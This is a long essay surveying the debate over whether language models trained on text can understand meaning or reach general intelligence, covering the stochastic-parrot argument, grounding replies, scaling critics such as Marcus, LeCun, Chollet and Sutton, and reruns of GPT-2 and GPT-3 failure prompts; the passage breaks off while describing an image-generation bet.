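The web is full of textbook exercises printed with their answers and code posted with its output. To predict the next token after an exercise, a model has to predict the answer, and GPT-3 learned that a result follows an equals sign without being told. In arithmetic and much of programming, then, text contains both the question and the result, whereas text about coconuts contains only the word. The argument from form is therefore weak for subjects whose objects people can write down, and much stronger for things people see, touch and eat.

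### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its best-known name, the "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. Much of the paper concerns bias, undocumented training data and other harms of large models. Its most quoted passage describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine ...".

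When people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes, wants and already knows. Readers build a similar, partial picture of an author they have never met. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that people cannot help doing this with generated text too, and so find intentions in it that nobody had. They write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" and give the example of GPT-3 continuing a prompt about a Russian mercenary group with questions, answers and a confident short biography of its leader.

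A generous reader can find an argument in a page of loosely connected sentences, which is a good explanation of why an essay by GPT-3 could seem thoughtful. It is a poor explanation of why a model gets a sum right, because 417 plus 386 equals 803 however generous the reader is. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on the reader either.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage line by line and has doubts about parts of it. The researchers had written that a model's text cannot come from communicative intent because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio acknowledges the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing that, but answers that the text preserves only the surface of these exchanges and that a model does not take part in them by reproducing it, since "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He finds it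 hardest to accept the claim that generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now uses human ratings to adjust models to an imagined reader.

Salvaggio also considers a model that can look up whether a train has left. He thinks this makes the model more useful without changing much about meaning, because the model receives the timetable as more text. A traveller reading the departure board also gets text, but the traveller has been on a train, so the example is again about grounding.

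In 2026 two of the paper's authors explained what they had meant by "stochastic parrots". WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes Bender calling the phrase "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand. On this reading, the phrase describes the systems and does not predict which tests a model will fail. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary of her June interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that she intended the phrase to apply to language models that generate text, and never as a label for all AI or as an insult.

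Her co-author Margaret Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, also distinguishes language models from the larger systems built around them. Mitchell rejects the idea that parroting means replaying stored text. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she writes that models "are not designed for verbatim playback" and instead parrot smaller spans that are likely to follow the preceding text. Recombining these spans can produce passages that nobody has written before.

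Whether a language model merely combines spans of its training text depends on how small the spans can be. If they are whole phrases, the description does not fit GPT-3's three-digit additions, very few of which appeared in its training text. If a span can be a single token, the description fits any text, including human writing, which also reuses familiar words. The difference between a parrot and a person would then be how they choose the pieces. The phrase "probabilistic information" does not specify this, because it covers everything from counting word pairs to carrying out addition.

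Mitchell's more important point is that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models are intelligent because the models write fluently. She calls this "an error in logic". She is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, and the error contributed a lot to the excitement over GPT-3's essays in 2020. But Chalmers based his hopes on the range of tasks one system could do, and Branwen based his on the scaling curves. Neither makes this error, though their arguments may fail for other reasons.

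### The Chinese room and related arguments

The octopus thought experiment derives from the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concludes that following rules for manipulating symbols, which is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding.

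The usual reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of person, book and room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Philosophers have not settled the matter. What matters most for the dispute over GPT-3's successors is that Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, so the man in the room, unlike the octopus, is never caught. No improvement in language models can therefore refute Searle's argument, but it also gives no way to predict what they will fail to do.

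In their 2020 article *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti compare answering questions to mowing a lawn. Nobody can tell from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mower cut the grass, even though the two are very different. Likewise, answers to sums and factual questions do not reveal what produced them. Floridi and Chiriatti thought that answers to other questions do, especially questions that require a grasp of meaning and context, and some of GPT-3's answers to such questions showed that a machine had produced them.

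The lawn comparison is a fair warning against inferring how a system works from the quality of its work. It does not support the article's dismissal of GPT-3 as a beginning of general AI, which would require knowing that later models would keep failing the questions that distinguish GPT-3 from a person. If a later model answers those questions as well as people do, its answers won't show how it produced them, and we would have to examine the model itself.

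In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of these models mainly as intelligent agents. They describe the models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, comparable to writing, print and libraries, and also to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise what many people know into a usable form. On this view, someone who asks a model how to treat a burn is consulting a summary of what people have written about burns, and it would be odd to ask whether the summary understands pain.

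This view describes well where most of a model's knowledge comes from and why it is useful. But a library catalogue, unlike a model, cannot add numbers whose sum appears in none of its books. A technology's role in society also doesn't settle how it works inside. A model could be a means of using what others have written and also contain something like a procedure for addition, just as an encyclopaedia's editor passes on other people's knowledge and understands some of it. The view does give a reason to doubt that such a model could go much beyond what people have already recorded, which is a question about what the model can do.

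### Meaning as the role of a concept

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, attack step 1 of Bender and Koller's argument. They deny that a word's meaning is mainly its connection to a thing. People understand "perpetual motion machine", which cannot exist, and "aphid-sized accordion", which presumably doesn't, and can reason that if there were a king of San Francisco, he would live in the Presidio.

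Their most persuasive example is the postage stamp, which most people would picture as a small piece of gummed paper. A country could also make its stamps of glass, or larger than a house for very big packages, or sell them as codes that exist only online. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, yet people would recognise each as a stamp, because one pays for it and it gets a letter delivered. A stamp is defined by its relation to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

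Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. If this is right, a model acquires part of the meaning of "stamp" when it learns how stamps relate to letters and post offices, and text is full of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill also conclude that researchers cannot determine what a model means by its words from its training data and objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

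The reply succeeds against the claim that text can teach no meaning at all. It is hard to say what important part of the meaning of "treaty" or "prime number" a well-read system would lack. The reply is less successful with "coconut". Text can teach that coconuts are hard, hairy and full of liquid, and how hardness affects a falling object, but not what any of this looks or feels like. Piantadosi and Hill accept this. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and suggest that perception and action like ours may lead to the richest understanding. So they defend understanding as having an internal model of a subject, and mostly concede the point about grounding.

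### Text as a trace of the world

According to step 3, nobody can recover a relation from one side of it. Piantadosi and Hill answer with an analogy. The moon's recorded positions are only numbers, but gravity produced them, so a scientist can work back from them to a theory of gravity. Likewise, people use their concepts to produce text, so its patterns carry information about those concepts. There is also a mathematical precedent. In some physical systems with several changing quantities, researchers can reconstruct the geometry of the whole system's behaviour by recording just one quantity over time. This shows that intuition is a bad guide to what a learner can recover from a narrow record, though it does not prove that the same is possible with text.

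Patterns learned from text can also help connect words to another language or to the world. Piantadosi and Hill report that researchers have taken word representations learned separately from text in two languages and matched them well enough to translate, without being told which words correspond. This is possible because the patterns of nearness and distance between words are similar enough in the two languages to line up. In another study, a model trained only on text recovered key features of how colours relate to each other. In a third, a few examples connecting words to real properties were enough for a language model to align the structure it had learned with the real one.

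A single labelled crate washed off A's island might therefore teach the octopus a lot. Once it had matched a few words to objects, its knowledge of how the other words relate would help it guess many of them. But it would need the crate, because an octopus that has only known text has nothing to match that text with, whereas two human languages line up because people with similar lives wrote both. This reply shows that a system can learn a great deal from text about how the world is arranged, enough to make step 3 false as a general rule. That knowledge makes grounding easier, but text alone does not complete it.

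### Words that refer because of their history

A different reply accepts step 1. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that meaning requires reference, but argue that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

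All Luke knows about Peano comes from one short article, which contained the same mistake. His one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, yet he still refers to Peano when he uses the name. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the name's history. Luke picked it up from people who picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Likewise, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

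A language model's training text comes out of the same history. The words in it are more than shapes because people have used them to refer to things, and this may be enough for the model's own use of "Peano" to refer to Peano. Whether it is enough depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled. They also point out that they are asking whether a model's words refer at all, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn what words refer to.

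The difference limits what the reply achieves. If the reply succeeds, a model's sentences are about the world and have some meaning before any reader interprets them. But this kind of reference requires little understanding. Luke's message is about Peano, even though Luke knows too little to teach the class. A model could likewise refer to bears without any understanding of how to deal with one. The reply also conflicts with Piantadosi and Hill's, since they deny that reference is essential to meaning, so a critic of Bender and Koller cannot accept both replies in full.

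*Agentic Large Language Models* lists one more response, from Ellie Pavlick, who holds that the question is empirical. She thinks that thought experiments alone cannot settle it, and that researchers should study whether the models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

### Claims that no performance could refute

Part of the sceptical case does not depend on what the models do, and critics consider this a weakness. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes and assesses seven claims that people make when they call a model a stochastic parrot.

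| What the claim says | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|
| The model only follows statistics of which token comes after which, with no meaningful internal states | Refuted |
| It gives right answers, but the process behind them is not reasoning | Hard to defend, unless reasoning requires one particular process by definition |
| Its competence is a surface pattern that will collapse on unfamiliar material | Testable, and weakening |
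| It cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | No longer holds |
| It cannot reason, because nobody can hold it answerable for what it says | Immune to engineering progress, but about social status |
| It has no goals of its own | Refuted as an observation, irrefutable as a definition |
| It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else that no computation provides | Immune to any demonstration |

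The simple statistical claim can be refuted without an experiment. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time and had a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of different passages that fill its window has more than 9,600 digits. No table of counts could cover them, so the model must compute its probabilities in some more compact way. One commenter objects that the 2021 paper never made this claim. The objection is fair, because Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish GPT-3 from older models that looked back at five words or fewer.

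In a footnote, they suggest that one way to tell communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it writes. Accountability matters when a chatbot gives someone false medical advice and we need to decide who is to blame, but it doesn't measure the quality of the advice. A model could write a flawless diagnosis and still fail the test, or write nonsense and pass because its owner has agreed to pay damages.

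The same goes for grounding when it is treated as a definition. A sceptic can reserve "understanding" for beings with bodies and senses without being mistaken, but that choice has no consequences for what a model can write, prove or work out. To show a limit on those abilities, the sceptic must name a written task that cannot be done without a body. Bender and Koller, to their credit, did name some, though addition was a bad choice. The claim about collapse on unfamiliar material is the only explicit prediction in the table that larger models will fail, so it is the one a believer in scaling most needs to answer.

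This also makes it hard to interpret the 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly over whether a text-only model could understand language. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its question concerned models with no images, tools or senses. Someone who answered no because models have never seen a coconut would have no reason to change that answer, no matter how many exams later models passed.

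Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that dropping the word "understanding" and talking only about statistics does not work in practice. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. Knowing that the model matched patterns in text does not help her judge the diagnosis, because that would be equally true if the diagnosis were absurd. A high score on medical tests is some help, but the model may have earned it with shortcuts, and she asked because this case is unusual. She needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how the disease causes its symptoms or only on which words tend to appear together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this amounts to asking whether the model understands the disease, whatever word she uses.

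## The case that text prediction needs something added to it

Many people who doubt that text prediction is enough still expect a machine to become generally intelligent eventually. They disagree with the scaling hypothesis only about what this will take. For a 2025 report on the future of AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Of the 475 people who answered, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

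By 2025 "current AI approaches" already included images and reinforcement learning, so the question was not about a larger GPT-3. Anyone who thinks that machines will never be generally intelligent could also have given the sceptical answer. The figure doesn't show what the respondents thought was missing. The best-known critics disagree about that, and some of their remedies conflict.

### Marcus: rules that hold beyond the examples

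The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made much the same objection since the 1990s. He told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models approximate the way people use language extremely well, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". A function here is a rule that turns an input into an output.

In 1998 Marcus trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed systematically on odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0 (six is 110) and every odd number ends in 1 (seven is 111). The training examples therefore fit both "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there". Given 111, the first rule produces 111 and the second produces 110. Training on more even numbers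 would not help a network choose between the rules, because both give the same answer for every even number.

A person would guess the copying rule because it is simpler, but these networks had no bias toward the simpler rule. However, a few odd numbers in the training set would have ruled out the wrong rule, and text on the internet contains many odd numbers. The experiment shows that a network can fail to learn an obvious rule when its examples leave out a whole class of cases, but it doesn't show how often this happens to a model trained on much of the web. Marcus thinks it happens often, and that today's much deeper networks still fail on inputs far from their training data.

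*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) gives a later example. Researchers had trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 50 million arithmetic records, and it still got many long multiplications wrong. That was before reasoning models, which can work through a multiplication step by step.

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with classical AI, in which programmers write facts and rules as explicit symbols. He compares neural networks to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and cites DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold as a successful hybrid. He admits that combining them would not be enough, because a system would also need to observe something and build a world model, a structured representation of how that thing works.

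In February 2025, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling has not worked". He expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers, and thought it would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI. The gains have come mostly in those fields, as he expected, but they have been far larger than the "mild improvements" he saw at the time.

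In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, reported that Astra kept compact symbolic notes while playing games it had never seen, recording things such as the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Symbols evidently do help, but Marcus had proposed building symbolic machinery to work with the network, and it is unclear whether OpenAI did that or the model learned to write such notes in training. If it learned to, the critics correctly identified what was missing but were wrong that someone would have to build it. Marcus says that little is known about how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is. By November, in *The great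 Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), his complaint was that the models lack reliability and may not improve fast enough to justify the money invested, which is a much weaker claim than that they cannot improve.

### LeCun: predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack knowledge of the physical world. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion. In July he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

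LeCun's favourite evidence is driving. In remarks carried by 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager has already had well over a decade of practice at seeing and moving, which he thinks is where people get their world model. More text would not replace that practice, because people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how far a cup slides before it tips over.

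The method used to predict text does not transfer easily to video. The next token always comes from a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film, and much of what changes between frames, such as the flutter of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. AMI Labs uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, in which a network compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts the next description instead of the next picture. If the network also takes a proposed action as input, the software can compare the predicted results of pushing a cup and lifting it, and choose the action whose result is closer to the goal.

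The teacher of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named. A model trained on text alone has had nothing like this, so Keller is a poor example for people who think language is enough. They often cite her, according to The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026). The column nevertheless calls language models "far more grounded than critics expected".

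LeCun now makes a large exception for mathematics and software development. In October 2026 he said that current AI otherwise replays the knowledge people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He says this is because these subjects involve predictable sequences, but a proof that nobody has found is hardly predictable. The likelier reason, which also limits Bender and Koller's argument, is that text can contain the objects of mathematics but not physical objects such as a cup on a table. LeCun's case is therefore much stronger for robots than for work that people can do entirely in writing. Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that he still expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that understand and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models.

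### Chollet and Sutskever: learning from few examples

Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, would call the first more intelligent. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, a high score on a familiar test is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise the score by adding training data. Case and Danger note in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no intelligence could solve any task by trying everything if it had unlimited resources.

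Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorising old ones should not help much. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement. In the 2025 version, people's median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Chollet meant the puzzles as a minimum requirement for general intelligence, not as proof of it.

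A defender of scaling can answer that a newborn baby does not start from nothing either. Evolution prepared its brain over hundreds of millions of years, and pretraining could be seen as the equivalent. If so, the amount of text a model reads in pretraining matters less than how quickly it learns something new afterwards. Chollet's definition allows for this because it separates what a system starts with from what it then learns, and ARC tests only the learning. The disagreement is over whether more pretraining makes later learning more efficient or merely leaves less to learn. GPT-3's few-shot learning was some evidence that it makes learning more efficient.

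Chollet prefers to add a search for short programs that explain the examples, guided by a neural network. Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network, which solved 13 per cent of one set of ARC puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combining it with the neural system that won the previous year's contest worked better than using either alone. This is encouraging for hybrids, although combining any two solvers that make different mistakes tends to help.

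Sutskever, from the opposite side of the dispute, reached a similar diagnosis. In the November 2025 interview in which he announced a return to "the age of research", he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique and another who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first, only more so. He thought this might explain why models that did so well on tests could introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, partly because the supply of text is finite. He did not say publicly what he would add, except that people seem to have a better way of judging their progress long before they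 reach a result.

### Sutton and continual learning

Criticism from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is awkward for supporters of scaling because they often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. This counts against Marcus, who would build in some of that knowledge. But Sutton told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models rely on human knowledge too, because they learn from what people have written.

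Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. A child who predicts that a tower of blocks will stand, and then sees it fall, learns something about blocks, but a language model that makes the same prediction doesn't see the result and so can't correct itself. He wants a system to pursue goals, act, observe the results and keep adjusting itself. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code already does part of this, but the developers choose the problems, and the learning stops when they release the model.

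Learning that persists after training ends is called continual learning. Few-shot learning does not persist, because the next conversation starts without what the model learned in the last one. Software can save notes and put them back into the prompt, much as a person with severe amnesia might use a notebook. This works well for a client's address but badly for a skill like judging which complaints are serious. Updating the parameters instead can damage abilities the network already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

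Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, argued in 2026 over how serious this limit is. Some cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who holds that a system trained to imitate people cannot become a continual learner, and who doubts that further training could turn it into one. Others suspected that the obstacle was mainly economic. If a company's copy of a model learned on the job, the company would have to start again whenever it moved to a new model, and new models come out every few months. One commenter calculated that a worker who learns 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five to ten. So continual learning would be of little use without the efficiency that Chollet and Sutskever want.

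### Pinker and Aaronson on the missing world model

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether scaling could make up for these shortcomings, and Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker was confident that people don't think the way GPT-3 works, but he treated whether enlarging such systems is a good way to build better AI as a separate question. He estimated that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. His estimate was too high, since GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to some 210 billion words, but that is still about 4,000 years of speech.

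On the second question, Pinker doubted that larger versions would avoid GPT-3's blunders, because huge training sets could at best compensate for models being "crippled by the lack of a world model". This could mean that the training text covers so many situations that the system rarely needs a world model, in which case it should fail in really new situations. But if a large enough training set forces the network to build a world model, the network no longer lacks one. Pinker did not consider this possibility in the exchange, and the scaling side was counting on it.

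Pinker also rejected the idea of general intelligence, so he shares only part of the third position. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which implies as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition either, but argued that a program that said whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster, would plainly count as superintelligent. Pinker replied that speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that thinking faster does not shorten experiments. Aaronson correctly objected that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's knack for finding the promising theories, but this does not answer Pinker's point about experiments.

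Aaronson expected the rest of the decade to settle much of the engineering question, and named some signs to watch for, including original mathematical proofs. These arrived in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge, and sums up Aaronson's reaction to the year's proofs as one expletive repeated four times. In October, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reminded Pinker of his 2022 doubts and pointed out that GPT-4 could already do the simple sums he had doubted. Pinker was wrong about the sums, but he had also written that success would not show that human language works like GPT-3, and test scores are not evidence either way on that question. In the letter that Alexander was answering, Pinker still held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and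 not others. He continued the argument in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which is mainly about whether AI could destroy humanity.

### How long a missing part would take to find

Alexander has another reply, which works even if the critics are right. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post from 2026, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and denies that this puts it far in the future. To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends it as the default when nobody knows what limits a trend. His estimates fit a simple formula. If the last breakthrough came a years ago, then

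chance of waiting more than t years for the next = a / (a + t)

Language models based on the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, date from 2017, so a, their age in years, is 9. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander adds that the new method would spread quickly because the computing power is already in place.

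The formula also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years. Its estimate depends heavily on which past advance the missing part would have to match. The table applies the formula to four of the milestones on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | One-in-four chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
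| Transformers and language models (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

This shows that AGI need not be decades away just because language models are not enough. Marcus does not claim that it must be, and told Hoffmann that a better idea could come tomorrow or might take a decade or more.

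Alexander also expects that if scaling stalled, the leading companies would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, then resume their progress. This assumes that one of the proposals would work once it had enough computing power. Marcus complains that investors' enthusiasm for language models has left "no oxygen" for alternatives. If he is right, there may be fewer well-developed proposals than Alexander supposes, though LeCun's billion dollars suggests that at least some money is available for them.

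Developers have already added so much to text prediction that it is also unclear what would count as a new paradigm. One of Alexander's readers remarked that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". No result could show that scaling was insufficient if every addition counts as scaling a language model, or prove the critics wrong if every addition counts as a new paradigm. Under either definition, Alexander's argument gives no reason to think that more parameters and more text alone would have been enough.

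## Whether GPT-3's failures went away in later models

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, so anyone could try them on a later model. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they concluded from these errors that more data gives "a better, more fluent approximation to language" but not trustworthy intelligence. If they were right, later models should have made the same errors or others of the same kind.

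### The prompts of 2020

Marcus published his GPT-2 examples in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020). Each prompt was the beginning of a passage for the model to continue. One described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". It had correctly continued similar sentences about Athens, Rome and Shanghai, but it got only one right out of five places that presumably come up less often in text. Its answers also changed between attempts. Asked three times which language a man from Delphi, "a place in Greece", most likely speaks, GPT-2 answered Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

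Marcus was replying to Sutskever, who had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus objected that people understand many sentences they could never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. That is true, but Sutskever's claim was that perfect prediction would bring understanding, not that understanding requires perfect prediction. The trophies example fits Sutskever's argument, since a better predictor would have written "three".

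OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit on the morning of a trial and remembers that he has a clean and very stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wore the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff escorted him to the courtroom. When a prompt mentioned clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-3 wrote, "I have a lot of clothes."

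Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died because sentences about death often follow sentences like those in the prompt. When they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe. They took little comfort in this, because nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They were right about that practical problem, but GPT-3 failed partly because it treated as fiction what they meant as a question. A writer who mentions a blocked nose and a failed sniff is usually preparing the reader for something bad, and GPT-3 was trained to continue stories plausibly.

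Marcus and Davis also deliberately chose hard prompts. They first tried candidate prompts on a game built on GPT-3 and left out those the game handled sensibly. Their examples show that GPT-3 could make such mistakes, but not how often it did.

### The 2022 rerun

In June 2022, Alexander ran Marcus's old prompts on OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He also tried a similar prompt for each, in case OpenAI had added the originals to the training data.

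| Prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | "five trophies" | "three" |
| One cookie on each of four plates | "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | "4" |
| The language of someone from Mykonos | "Creole" | "Greek" |
| What leaks from a broken water bottle | "roughly 6-8 drops of beer" | about two-thirds of the water |
| Where the keys are after their owner left them in a pub and went home | "on that old genie in a little tower" | "in my purse" |

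The newer model got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. It scored four and a half on six of Marcus and Davis's prompts. In two of its correct answers, the drinker now takes a sip to find out whether the grape juice has spoiled the taste, and the clothes are at the dry cleaner's. It got half a mark for its answer about the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but realised that he would have to apologise for it.

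Alexander defended some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people in Trenton, New Jersey, grow up speaking English. But an American writing in English is unlikely to mention being fluent in it, so "Spanish" is a good prediction of the text. When he asked directly for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model wrote "English".

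Davis noticed that Alexander had rerun only prompts that the older models had failed, so the test could show improvement but not decline. Luck alone would also have raised the score. Suppose a model gets any prompt of this kind right half the time, at random. If its failures are run again on the same model, about half will come out right, although nothing has improved. Davis went back to the full set of questions from the 2020 article and found a smaller change. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but it also got some questions wrong that the older one had not.

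The rerun cannot show that size was responsible for the improvement, although Alexander called his post "AI Size Solves Flubs". In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on examples and ratings from people. That training teaches a model to treat a prompt as a question to answer, and several of the old failures occurred because GPT-3 did not do this.

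Marcus's main reply was that what matters is whether "the general phenomena" go away, not the particular strings of words. He agreed that the chance of a right answer on any given example had risen, but saw "zero qualitative change" and gave a new example from Davis. Asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and told to think step by step, GPT-3 gave a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

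This is a reasonable standard, because a developer can fix a model's response to one sentence without fixing anything else, but it is hard to apply. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning, and added that it might take three paragraphs to break the model instead of one. Two people can write several hundred prompts in a day, so they would find plenty of failures whether the model failed on one prompt in fifty or one in two. The bet does not distinguish between these failure rates, though the difference would matter greatly to anyone using the model.

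### The image bet

Alexander's rerun grew out of an argument about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew images from written descriptions. It usually included the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. For example, it would put lipstick meant for a fox on the astronaut holding the fox. A reader called Vitor saw the same fault in language models and thought fixing it would require "an actual internal world model". Alexander expected a few months of further research to be enough, and the two bet $100.

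Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image program available would receive five prompts and draw ten images for each. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten images matched it in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes to win. One prompt called for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven carrying a key sat on a woman's shoulder. Another called for a llama with a bell on its tail. People also tried the prompts on earlier programs.

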